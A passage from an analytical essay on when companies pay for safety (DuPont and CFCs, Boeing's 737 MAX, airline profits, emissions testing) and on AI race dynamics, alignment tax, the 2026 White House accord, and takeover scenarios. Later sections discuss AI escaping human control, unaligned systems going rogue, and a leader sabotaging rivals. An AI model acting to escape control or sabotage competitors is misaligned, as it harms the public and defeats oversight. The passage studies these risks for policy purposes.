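Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays, foams and electronics. In the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of US CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997, *There's Money in the Air*). In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs rise into the stratosphere and break down the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light.

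DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat, but it lobbied against regulation in the meantime. Consumer-goods companies nevertheless began to abandon CFC sprays in 1975, and US restrictions followed. European governments rejected that approach, so producers such as Britain's ICI and France's Atochem kept selling CFCs for sprays. Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that DuPont and other American producers lost 20% of the global market because of the US action. That action also left them with idle factories and little power to raise prices.

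Falkner (2005) reports in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that DuPont spent about $70 million on research into CFC substitutes in the late 1970s. The company withdrew the funding in the early 1980s, when new scientific estimates of ozone damage were lower and the Reagan administration showed little interest in further limits. The substitutes cost more to make, so customers wouldn't buy them while CFCs were available.

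British scientists discovered the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. The following year, two DuPont scientists calculated that growing CFC production would significantly reduce ozone in almost every scenario they tested. In September 1986 DuPont announced that it supported an international limit on production, which broke the industry's united opposition.

By then limits also made commercial sense for DuPont. CFCs earned it little, but it expected the substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times as much. Making them required advanced chemical engineering and hundreds of millions of dollars in capital, which kept small producers out. Customers could bear the higher price because CFCs were a tiny part of the cost of what they made. If a $500 refrigerator contained $2 worth of CFCs (invented figures), a tenfold price increase would add $18, or less than 4%. DuPont lacked only a market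 for the substitutes, which a worldwide limit on CFCs would create.

DuPont still wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years, rather than the 10 years that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was seeking. The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, required a 50% cut in CFC production by 2000. DuPont's support for the treaty also depended on assurances from US officials that its terms wouldn't give European producers an advantage. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Within a week DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs entirely, which the treaty didn't require.

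A DuPont manager told Congress that nobody mentioned the financial consequences that week. This may be true, but the company had studied them two years earlier. Another manager, quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, said that chemical companies earn their profits when a product is new and again when it is on its way out. DuPont's CFC patents expired in the 1940s, according to Smith's *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995* (1998), which rules out some observers' suspicion that the company supported a ban because the patents were running out.

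DuPont's European rivals at first suspected that it had made a secret breakthrough in substitutes. After the treaty was signed, 13 producers from around the world shared the work of testing whether the new chemicals were toxic or harmful to the environment, so none of them had to pay for all the tests. They competed fiercely on everything else. In 1989 DuPont said it would begin commercial production of HFC-134a, the leading replacement in refrigeration, by the end of 1990, several months before ICI was expected to start.

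Governments agreed in 1990 to end CFC production by 2000, and the US later moved its deadline up to the end of 1995. DuPont profited less than it had hoped. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning or did without cleaning. Congress taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs and restricted some substitutes because they also damage ozone, though less than CFCs do.

DuPont's warnings about cost proved unreliable. The Cry Wolf Project, a site that collects industry predictions like these, cites the company's January 1990 testimony that ending CFCs by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption". A year later, with its substitutes closer to market, DuPont was urging the EPA to speed up the timetable.

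### Boeing and the cost of a simulator

Boeing avoided a safety cost in circumstances almost opposite to GM's. It shared the market for large airliners with one strong competitor, Airbus, which launched the fuel-saving A320neo in December 2010. Boeing answered with the 737 MAX, an updated version of its best-selling jet. According to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*, congressional investigators later found that "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with the A320neo led to extensive efforts to cut costs and keep to the schedule.

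A large part of the MAX's appeal was that pilots who already flew the 737 could switch to it without expensive simulator training. Under a contract signed in December 2011, Boeing had to cut the price of every MAX it delivered to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required such training, according to the investigators' report quoted by AirInsight. That contract alone could have cost Boeing up to $400 million, according to CBS News.

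The MAX had a new system, MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilot and relied on a single sensor at a time. In 2016 an engineer who had watched a pilot struggle in a simulator asked about repeated activations of MCAS, and another employee questioned its use of only one sensor. Boeing dismissed such questions or didn't investigate them thoroughly. It avoided presenting MCAS as a new function because doing so might have brought closer scrutiny and a training requirement. Hours after the FAA approved a redesign of the system, Boeing got the agency's permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual.

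Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, and 346 people died. The Lion Air plane had developed the same fault the day before it crashed. According to the final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, written by its Democratic staff, a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit that day recognised the problem and told the crew to switch off power to the part MCAS was moving. That crew landed safely. Simulator training might not have prevented the crashes, but pilots who knew what to do could recover from the fault.

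The saving was small compared with the price of the plane. Lion Air's 2011 order for 230 Boeing 737s was worth $22 billion, or about $96 million per plane, so a $1 million discount would be about 1% of the price. Airlines usually pay much less than the announced price, so the true share may have been 2% or more. Levin (2020) notes in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says* that the crashes grounded Boeing's best-selling jet and cost the company billions of dollars.

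Both manufacturers needed the FAA's approval to sell planes to American airlines, so in one sense they were already subject to a common rule. But a training requirement for the MAX would have raised Boeing's costs and not Airbus's. A rule that applies to everyone can therefore cost one company much more than its rival, which gives that company a reason to evade it. The FAA was also poorly placed to stop Boeing, since the investigators judged the agency's oversight "grossly insufficient".

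### Do profitable airlines have fewer accidents?

GM had money to spare and Boeing was under pressure, yet both avoided the cost, so these two cases can't show whether financial comfort makes companies safer. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested this on 35 large US airlines between 1957 and 1986. In simplified form, she assumed that

expected accidents = flights × e^(*b* × last year's profit margin + other factors)

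where a negative *b* means that more profitable airlines have fewer accidents. The other factors included the length of flights, the airline's experience, how much it flew abroad or in Alaska, and the year. She used the previous year's margin because an accident reduces profits in the year it happens, which would make unprofitable airlines look dangerous for the wrong reason.

Rose's main estimate of *b* was −0.97. This means that if an airline's operating margin rose by 7.6 percentage points, a typical variation, its accident rate would fall by about 7%, from 3.42 to 3.17 per million flights at the rates of the early 1980s. The estimate falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, but the effect was larger and clearer when she compared each airline only with its own record over time. This counts against the idea that profits and safety are linked only because some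 airlines have good managers who produce both.

The effect came mostly from the smaller airlines, where the same rise in margin went with roughly 15–20% fewer accidents. Rose found no clear effect for the largest airlines. Accidents are too rare to be sure that the two groups differ, but she found the same pattern in reports of less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986. A one-point rise in margin went with 4–8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines and slightly more at large ones. Incident reports are weaker evidence, because a careful airline may report more of its incidents.

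Rose suggests that large airlines' spending on safety varies less with profits because they may find it easier to raise money or because the FAA may watch them more closely. In either case, extra profit seems to improve safety at companies short of money. The study gives no reason to expect a financially secure company to become more careful as it gets richer.

A later study partly contradicts hers. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes research by Madsen on 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. He found airlines were safest when their profits were much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10% departure from an airline's profit goal, in either direction, was associated with a 7% lower chance of an accident.

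Madsen's explanation is that an airline close to its goal may trim safety spending slightly to reach it, perhaps without anyone deciding to take more risk. Rose and Madsen both found that very good years are safe, but they differed on very bad ones. Their studies cover different periods, and Rose measured an airline's profitability, while Madsen measured its distance from its own target. If Madsen is right, the temptation to cut safety spending is greatest when a small saving would be enough to meet a target. A company nearly level with its rival may be in a similar position.

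### Competition and lenient emissions tests

The best evidence that competition can weaken safety standards comes from garages that test car exhausts. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28,001,355 tests at 11,423 sites in New York State. The state sets the price of a test, so garages can't compete on price. Drivers want to pass, and a garage that passes a car that pollutes too much may keep a customer who spends thousands of dollars a year on repairs.

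Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised the share of cars that passed by 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 after adjusting for the neighbourhood and the car's age, mileage and model. About 7% of cars failed, so Bennett and colleagues describe the smaller figure as one extra pass for every 100 cars that should fail. That is probably a little high, because they also cite estimates that garages fraudulently pass 20–50% of the cars that should fail. If so, 9–14% of all cars should fail, and each competitor adds 0.5 to 0.8 passes for every 100 cars that should fail. But the effect accumulates. Pass rates kept rising up to about the sixth competitor, and the first raised them by about three times the average.

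Several comparisons indicate that competition causes this leniency:

- Sites that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as a city's police cars, didn't become more lenient when other garages were nearby.
- New garages, most of which close within two years, responded about four times as strongly to competitors as established ones.
- Competition had almost no effect on the results of luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to go elsewhere.
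- It also had almost no effect on cars from 2001 onwards, for which the rules made a common method of cheating harder. For cars from 1996 to 2000, each competitor raised the pass rate by 0.25 points.

The last comparison, between old and new cars, matters most for policy. The competitors, customers and temptation to cheat were the same for both, but the effect disappeared where cheating was difficult.

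Competition can also lead companies to spend more on safety. *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) describes a study in which companies under competitive pressure spent more on safety and had lower injury rates. Misconduct significantly harmed a company's later sales performance only when the company faced such pressure, presumably because its customers could buy elsewhere.

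The two findings are compatible. Competition gives customers more power, so its effect depends on what they want and what they can find out. Drivers reward a garage for breaking the rules, while many customers will leave a company after a scandal. In a theoretical model of the same problem (Thanassoulis, 2022), markets with many small firms aren't vulnerable to misconduct if the firms respond to new competitors by specialising, or if the wrongdoing provokes an emotional response. For AI, this would mean competition improves the kinds of safety that customers notice and want, and weakens those that only inconvenience them.

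### What separated payment from avoidance

The table compares the four cases on the conditions that seem most likely to explain them.

| Company | Cost of safety | Could buyers see the safety? | Rule binding rivals | Gain from the safer product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo | Royalties and a belt in every car | Yes | None | A reputation for safety |
| DuPont | A large but barely profitable product | The public knew of the ozone hole | A treaty, which it supported | Substitutes at 5–10 times the price |
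| GM | Better equipment in every car | Often not | None until 1966 | Little that its managers recognised |
| Boeing | At least $1 million a plane for one customer | No | FAA approval, weakly enforced | None, since training made the plane harder to sell |

The size of the cost explains surprisingly little. Boeing balked at perhaps 1–2% of a plane's price, while DuPont gave up an entire product. DuPont's sacrifice was smaller than it looked because the product earned so little and the company expected to sell something better in its place. What counts is the profit a company expects to lose overall, including whatever it gains from the safer product and whatever it would lose in a disaster. A purely commercial company pays for safety if

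*C* < *G* + *q* × *L*

where *C* is the cost, *G* is the commercial gain, *L* is what a disaster would cost the company, and *q* is how much the company thinks the precaution reduces the chance of having to bear that cost. With *C* at $400 million, no gain and an invented *L* of $5 billion, the precaution is worthwhile only if *q* is above 8%. Boeing's engineers made faulty assumptions about MCAS, so its managers may have put *q* far below that. A company that underestimates the danger can therefore refuse even a cheap precaution that would have saved it money.

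Liability raises *q* and *L*, but only if a court can trace the harm to the company. As long as carmakers could blame drivers, they had little to fear from most crashes. Nobody with skin cancer could show whose CFCs had caused it. Investigators quickly traced the MAX crashes to Boeing, but the prospect of being found responsible hadn't changed the company's earlier decisions. Liability is also limited, because a company can't lose more than it owns. This is one reason economists expect firms close to bankruptcy to take more risks, and it would apply even to a rich company if the possible disaster were large enough.

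Customers can reward only the safety they can see. Savage, who has studied airline competition, observes that safety is arguably the most important quality of air travel, but airlines rarely compete on it openly. He attributes this to market failures that give mainstream airlines little reason to differ on safety. Passengers can't inspect an airline's maintenance or a plane's software, just as GM's customers couldn't test a door hinge. An AI company's customers can tell whether a model follows instructions, but not whether it has hidden aims.

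Rules that applied to every competitor changed companies' behaviour in the two cases where officials could enforce them. American carmakers had to fit equipment they had resisted, and CFC producers everywhere had to find substitutes. Such rules can also turn a leader into an ally of regulation. DuPont had more research experience than most of its rivals, so it had less to lose and more to gain from a worldwide limit. Maxwell and Briscoe call such an alliance with environmentalists "the green and the greedy", and recommend that regulators look for companies that stand to gain from a rule. But such a company will also try to shape the rule, as DuPont did when it argued for a slow transition and defended its own substitutes.

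Only one condition in the table, a commercial gain, clearly separates the companies that paid for safety from those that didn't. Volvo acted without a rule requiring it to, and the costs varied too much to explain the decisions.

### Survivable failures and leads without months

With only four cases and at least five possible explanations, a pattern can easily arise by chance. These cases are also famous because something dramatic happened. A company that spends an extra 2% on safety and has no accidents doesn't attract a congressional investigation or a business-school case study, so the record probably understates how often leaders pay for safety. It may also omit companies that skimped on safety and were lucky.

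Society survived these failures and could learn from them. American carmakers fitted better equipment after decades of deaths, and regulators grounded the MAX after the second crash. DuPont's years of resistance did lasting harm, but the damage built up slowly enough for governments to act. Scientists documented the healing of the ozone layer about 30 years after the phase-out decision, according to INSEAD (2026). If a very capable AI system escaped human control, people might not get another chance to write the rules.

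These companies' leads also differed in kind from an AI company's. An AI company that delays a model to make it safe gives its rivals time to catch up. GM's lead was in market share, which doesn't measure how long Ford would have needed to match its cars, and stronger hinges wouldn't have given Ford extra time to do so. Of the four companies, only DuPont had a lead that can be measured in months, over ICI in making HFC-134a. HFC-134a was itself the safer product, so every month DuPont spent developing it extended that lead instead of using it up.

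## What happens if the leader pays and its rivals do not?

A developer that uses its lead to work on alignment makes only its own AI safe. If its nearest rival is six months behind and does no safety work, the rival will soon have an equally capable system that nobody has aligned. The LessWrong post *alignment is not all you need* warns that developers in a hurry to deploy first might not properly implement even a complete solution.

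In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Kokotajlo raised the more general concern that if a plan relies on aligned AI competing with unaligned AI, at least one unaligned system will gain an advantage by cutting corners that the aligned ones won't. The size of this advantage depends on how large the alignment tax remains after the leader has built its first safe system.

### Paying once or paying every time

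Suppose the leader spends nine months finding a training method that adds almost nothing to the cost of a model. This is a one-off tax, and a rival that learns the method doesn't have to spend the nine months. With a continuing tax, such as a month of checks before each new model starts work, rivals that copy the precaution also bear the tax on every new model.

Kokotajlo's 2020 post gives an example of each kind, though he called his judgements "mere hot takes". He thought that training advanced AI to have human values would take a long time to get right, but would then add little cost and lose little performance. Another approach is to train AI to imitate people and then scale it up while keeping it aligned. He expected this to be ready sooner, but to produce systems that cost more and perform less well.

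A fixed handicap, such as needing more training compute for every model, shortens the lead only once. The lead keeps shrinking only if the tax slows the leader's progress, for instance because its AI researchers must wait for checks that a rival's researchers skip.

### How long a shrinking lead lasts

Suppose capability doubles every four months and the leader is six months ahead, which makes its models about 2.8 times as capable as its rival's (2^(6/4)). If safety work slows the leader's progress by 10%, it makes 10.8 months of progress in a year while the rival makes 12. Its lead shrinks by 1.2 months a year and lasts five years. With a 50% slowdown, the lead lasts one year.

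In general, a lead of *L* months lasts

*L* / (*r* − *r*′) months

where *r* is the leader's slowdown and *r*′ is the rival's, both as fractions. The doubling time doesn't affect this result, only how much capability each lost month represents. The table assumes that the rival has no slowdown. It includes a two-month lead because the leader will probably have used up most of its original lead on its first safe system.

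| Leader's slowdown | Lead lost per year | A six-month lead lasts | A two-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6 months | 10 years | 3 years 4 months |
| 10% | 1.2 months | 5 years | 20 months |
| 25% | 3 months | 2 years | 8 months |
| 50% | 6 months | 1 year | 4 months |

Theft and imitation would shorten the time rivals need to catch up. The leader could lengthen it by using its better AI to speed up its own research. If that AI made research 12% faster, it would cancel out a 10% slowdown.

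The *AI 2040* alignment roadmap describes four ways the race could end without anyone building a misaligned superintelligence. The leader could share an alignment method that takes few extra resources, stay ahead of its rivals while still doing the alignment work, get governments to restrict them, or stop them by force or sabotage.

### Sharing a cheap method

If the alignment tax is low enough, the leader can give its method to competitors and expect them to use it. The world would then have many aligned AI systems with no single owner. The leader doesn't need to stay ahead for this to work, but the ongoing tax has to be close to zero, because closely matched rivals may refuse even a small delay, as they did in Han and colleagues' model.

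Rivals must also be able to apply the method correctly, including to models that differ from the leader's. The roadmap says it is plausible that they would fail, but adds that this is a convenient belief for a company that wants to stay ahead. Even a free and effective method can spread slowly, as Volvo's seat belt did.

Another option in the roadmap is for the leader to stop improving its models and let rivals overtake it. The leader could then put all its resources into safety research and give the results to whichever company is about to hand its work over to AI. Giving up its lead would also show governments and competitors that it took the danger seriously. According to the roadmap, this is probably unrealistic because chief executives would push hard to stay ahead.

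In Gan's takeoff model, labs that immediately published all their capability findings would slow to the pace that is best for them jointly, because no lab could get ahead of the others and each would bear all the danger its own research added. In practice, labs would publish late and incompletely, and their findings would also reach foreign rivals.

Even if every developer adopts a good alignment method, people may use aligned systems to do harm. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that AI capable of improving itself may spread to more and more owners until a disaster occurs.

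### Staying ahead while still paying

If the tax stays high, competitors racing hard won't adopt the leader's method, and according to the roadmap, their systems will very likely go rogue. The leader must then stay far enough ahead that its own AI can deal with theirs.

The leader can bear a slowdown equal to its remaining lead divided by the time it must stay in front. Over an 18-month takeoff, a leader with six months left could bear a slowdown of up to 33% (6/18), and one with two months left could bear up to 11%. If the race continued for another five years, those limits would fall to about 8% and 3%. The leader could therefore stay in front with a moderate tax if the dangerous period is short, but not with a heavy one.

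The dangerous period may not end when AI surpasses human researchers. The roadmap describes a further race in which AI systems develop advanced physical technology, such as molecular-scale machines, and progress speeds up again. A leader that stayed ahead in software could still lose this race if its precautions slowed it too much.

A leader that succeeds could end up with far more power than any other company or government, so others might try to stop it first. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence, modelled on nuclear deterrence, in which states sabotage any rival's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI. A company that tried to stay permanently ahead could become a target even if its AI was perfectly safe.

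### Rules that bind every developer

Governments could instead require every developer to use the safe method, however large its tax. If the rule slows them all equally, *r* − *r*′ is zero and the lead doesn't shrink, so developers can bear a much larger continuing tax under a common rule than any of them could alone.

A larger tax gives companies more to gain from cheating, however. If inspectors take three months to notice that a company has dropped its precautions, the company gains 0.3 months on its rivals under a 10% tax and 1.5 months under a 50% tax. A rule that imposes a large tax therefore needs faster and more reliable inspection. It must also cover foreign developers, or they will overtake the ones that comply. 80,000 Hours describes the agreement between the US and China in *AI 2040* as a "verified deal", meaning that neither country has to take the other's word.

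The roadmap advises a leading company to use its AI to help bring about such rules. The AI could design ways to verify agreements without exposing company secrets, search for hidden projects, and show governments the dangers. The roadmap also mentions another kind of regulation, in which the leader persuades the government to bar everyone else from building advanced AI. That would protect the leader from careless rivals, but it would give one company a legal monopoly on the technology.

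### The White House accord

The US took a voluntary approach on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company committed itself to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and stop models from breaking into computer systems
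- an internal team that makes sure these controls work and that someone fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the work and receives the auditors' reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which Gan notes may raise antitrust concerns.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, it sets no penalties, no federal agency supervises compliance, and it doesn't specify in detail what the auditors must test. No Chinese company signed it, and some American technology companies didn't either. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the chief executives of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting without signing.

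The companies have since agreed on some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December they promised to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" have the board committees review compliance by that January date.

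The accord could slightly reduce the competitive disadvantage of safety, since all six companies have promised to pay for audits. But each company chooses its own auditor, so one could hire a demanding firm and another a lenient one. New York's inspection garages passed more cars when drivers could easily go elsewhere, and auditors who depend on AI companies for business could face similar pressure to be lenient.

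The accord doesn't limit how fast a company develops its models, so it doesn't slow the race in Gan's model, where a lab gains as much as before from speeding up. If every lab in the same model raised safety research from 5% to 25% of its compute, the labs would respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%, leaving nothing for customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. With the same share for safety and a common rule on capability research, it would fall to 4%. A promise by one lab to slow down would achieve only about a quarter of the benefit of such a rule.

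The model doesn't measure how well audits work. A good auditor might find a fault that persuades a board to delay a model, which would make the accord more useful than Gan's figures suggest. The text also doesn't rule out turning the four layers into law, which would make the audits compulsory but still let each company choose its own pace.

### Stopping rivals by force or sabotage

A leader that permanently stopped its rivals could bear almost any continuing alignment tax, since nobody would be left to overtake it. Until then, it would still need a lead large enough to let it act, and it would have to find and disable every competing project and prevent new ones from starting. A company that did this would be using powers that normally belong to governments, and would probably be breaking the law.

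*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that an attempt to prevent an AI disaster by limited means, such as breaking into rivals' software and monitoring everyone, could fail or escalate into nuclear war. It also suggests that a company's leaders may not dare to try. A government would be more likely to act, but the risk of nuclear war would then be greater, because a rival state could not easily tell such an attack from an attempt to dominate it.

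Success would also be dangerous, because whoever controlled the leading AI could escape the usual limits on power. Elections, courts and competitors may have little force against someone who can disable any opponent. Scott Alexander warns in *Introducing Plan A* of a "permanent techno-oligarchy", which he treats as an alternative to the end of the world, not as a good result. The danger is worse if the leader mistakenly believes its AI is aligned, because it would have given a misaligned AI the means and permission to attack everyone who might have stopped it.

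### Could aligned systems contain a few unaligned ones?

A more hopeful view is that a few unaligned systems won't matter much if most AI is aligned. Aligned systems could repair software before unaligned ones attack it, watch for suspicious activity and help governments respond. Societies contain crime in a similar way, without preventing every offence. The world could then survive some developers refusing the leader's method, as long as enough others adopted it.

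This assumes that aligned systems keep a large advantage in resources, which depends on the size of the continuing tax. Suppose they start with 99% of the world's AI computing power, and the computing power of unaligned systems doubles every four months (these figures are invented). If the tax makes the aligned systems' computing power grow 10% more slowly, the unaligned systems take about 22 years to catch up. If it grows 50% more slowly, they take less than four and a half years. Governments would have time to act under a moderate tax, but might not under a heavy one.

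Kokotajlo thought it plausible that a system gains little by sacrificing things people value. If so, aligned AI would be at serious risk only where competition on cost and performance was extremely intense. He suggested hoping for a race in which arriving early matters moderately. In such a race, developers would have time to align their systems, but small differences in efficiency wouldn't accumulate over decades.

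Containment also works only if attacking isn't much easier than defending. If unaligned systems could do irreparable damage with a tenth of the defenders' computing power, the times in the example would fall to 11 years and just over two years. Some attacks might need far less computing power. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that widely available AI with expert skills in hacking or virology would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. Aligned systems might develop a vaccine quickly, but people would still have to make and distribute it.

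The hopeful view fails if one unaligned system can improve so fast that the others have no time to respond. It also fails if most of the supposedly aligned systems share a hidden fault, which is more likely if every developer has copied the leader's method.
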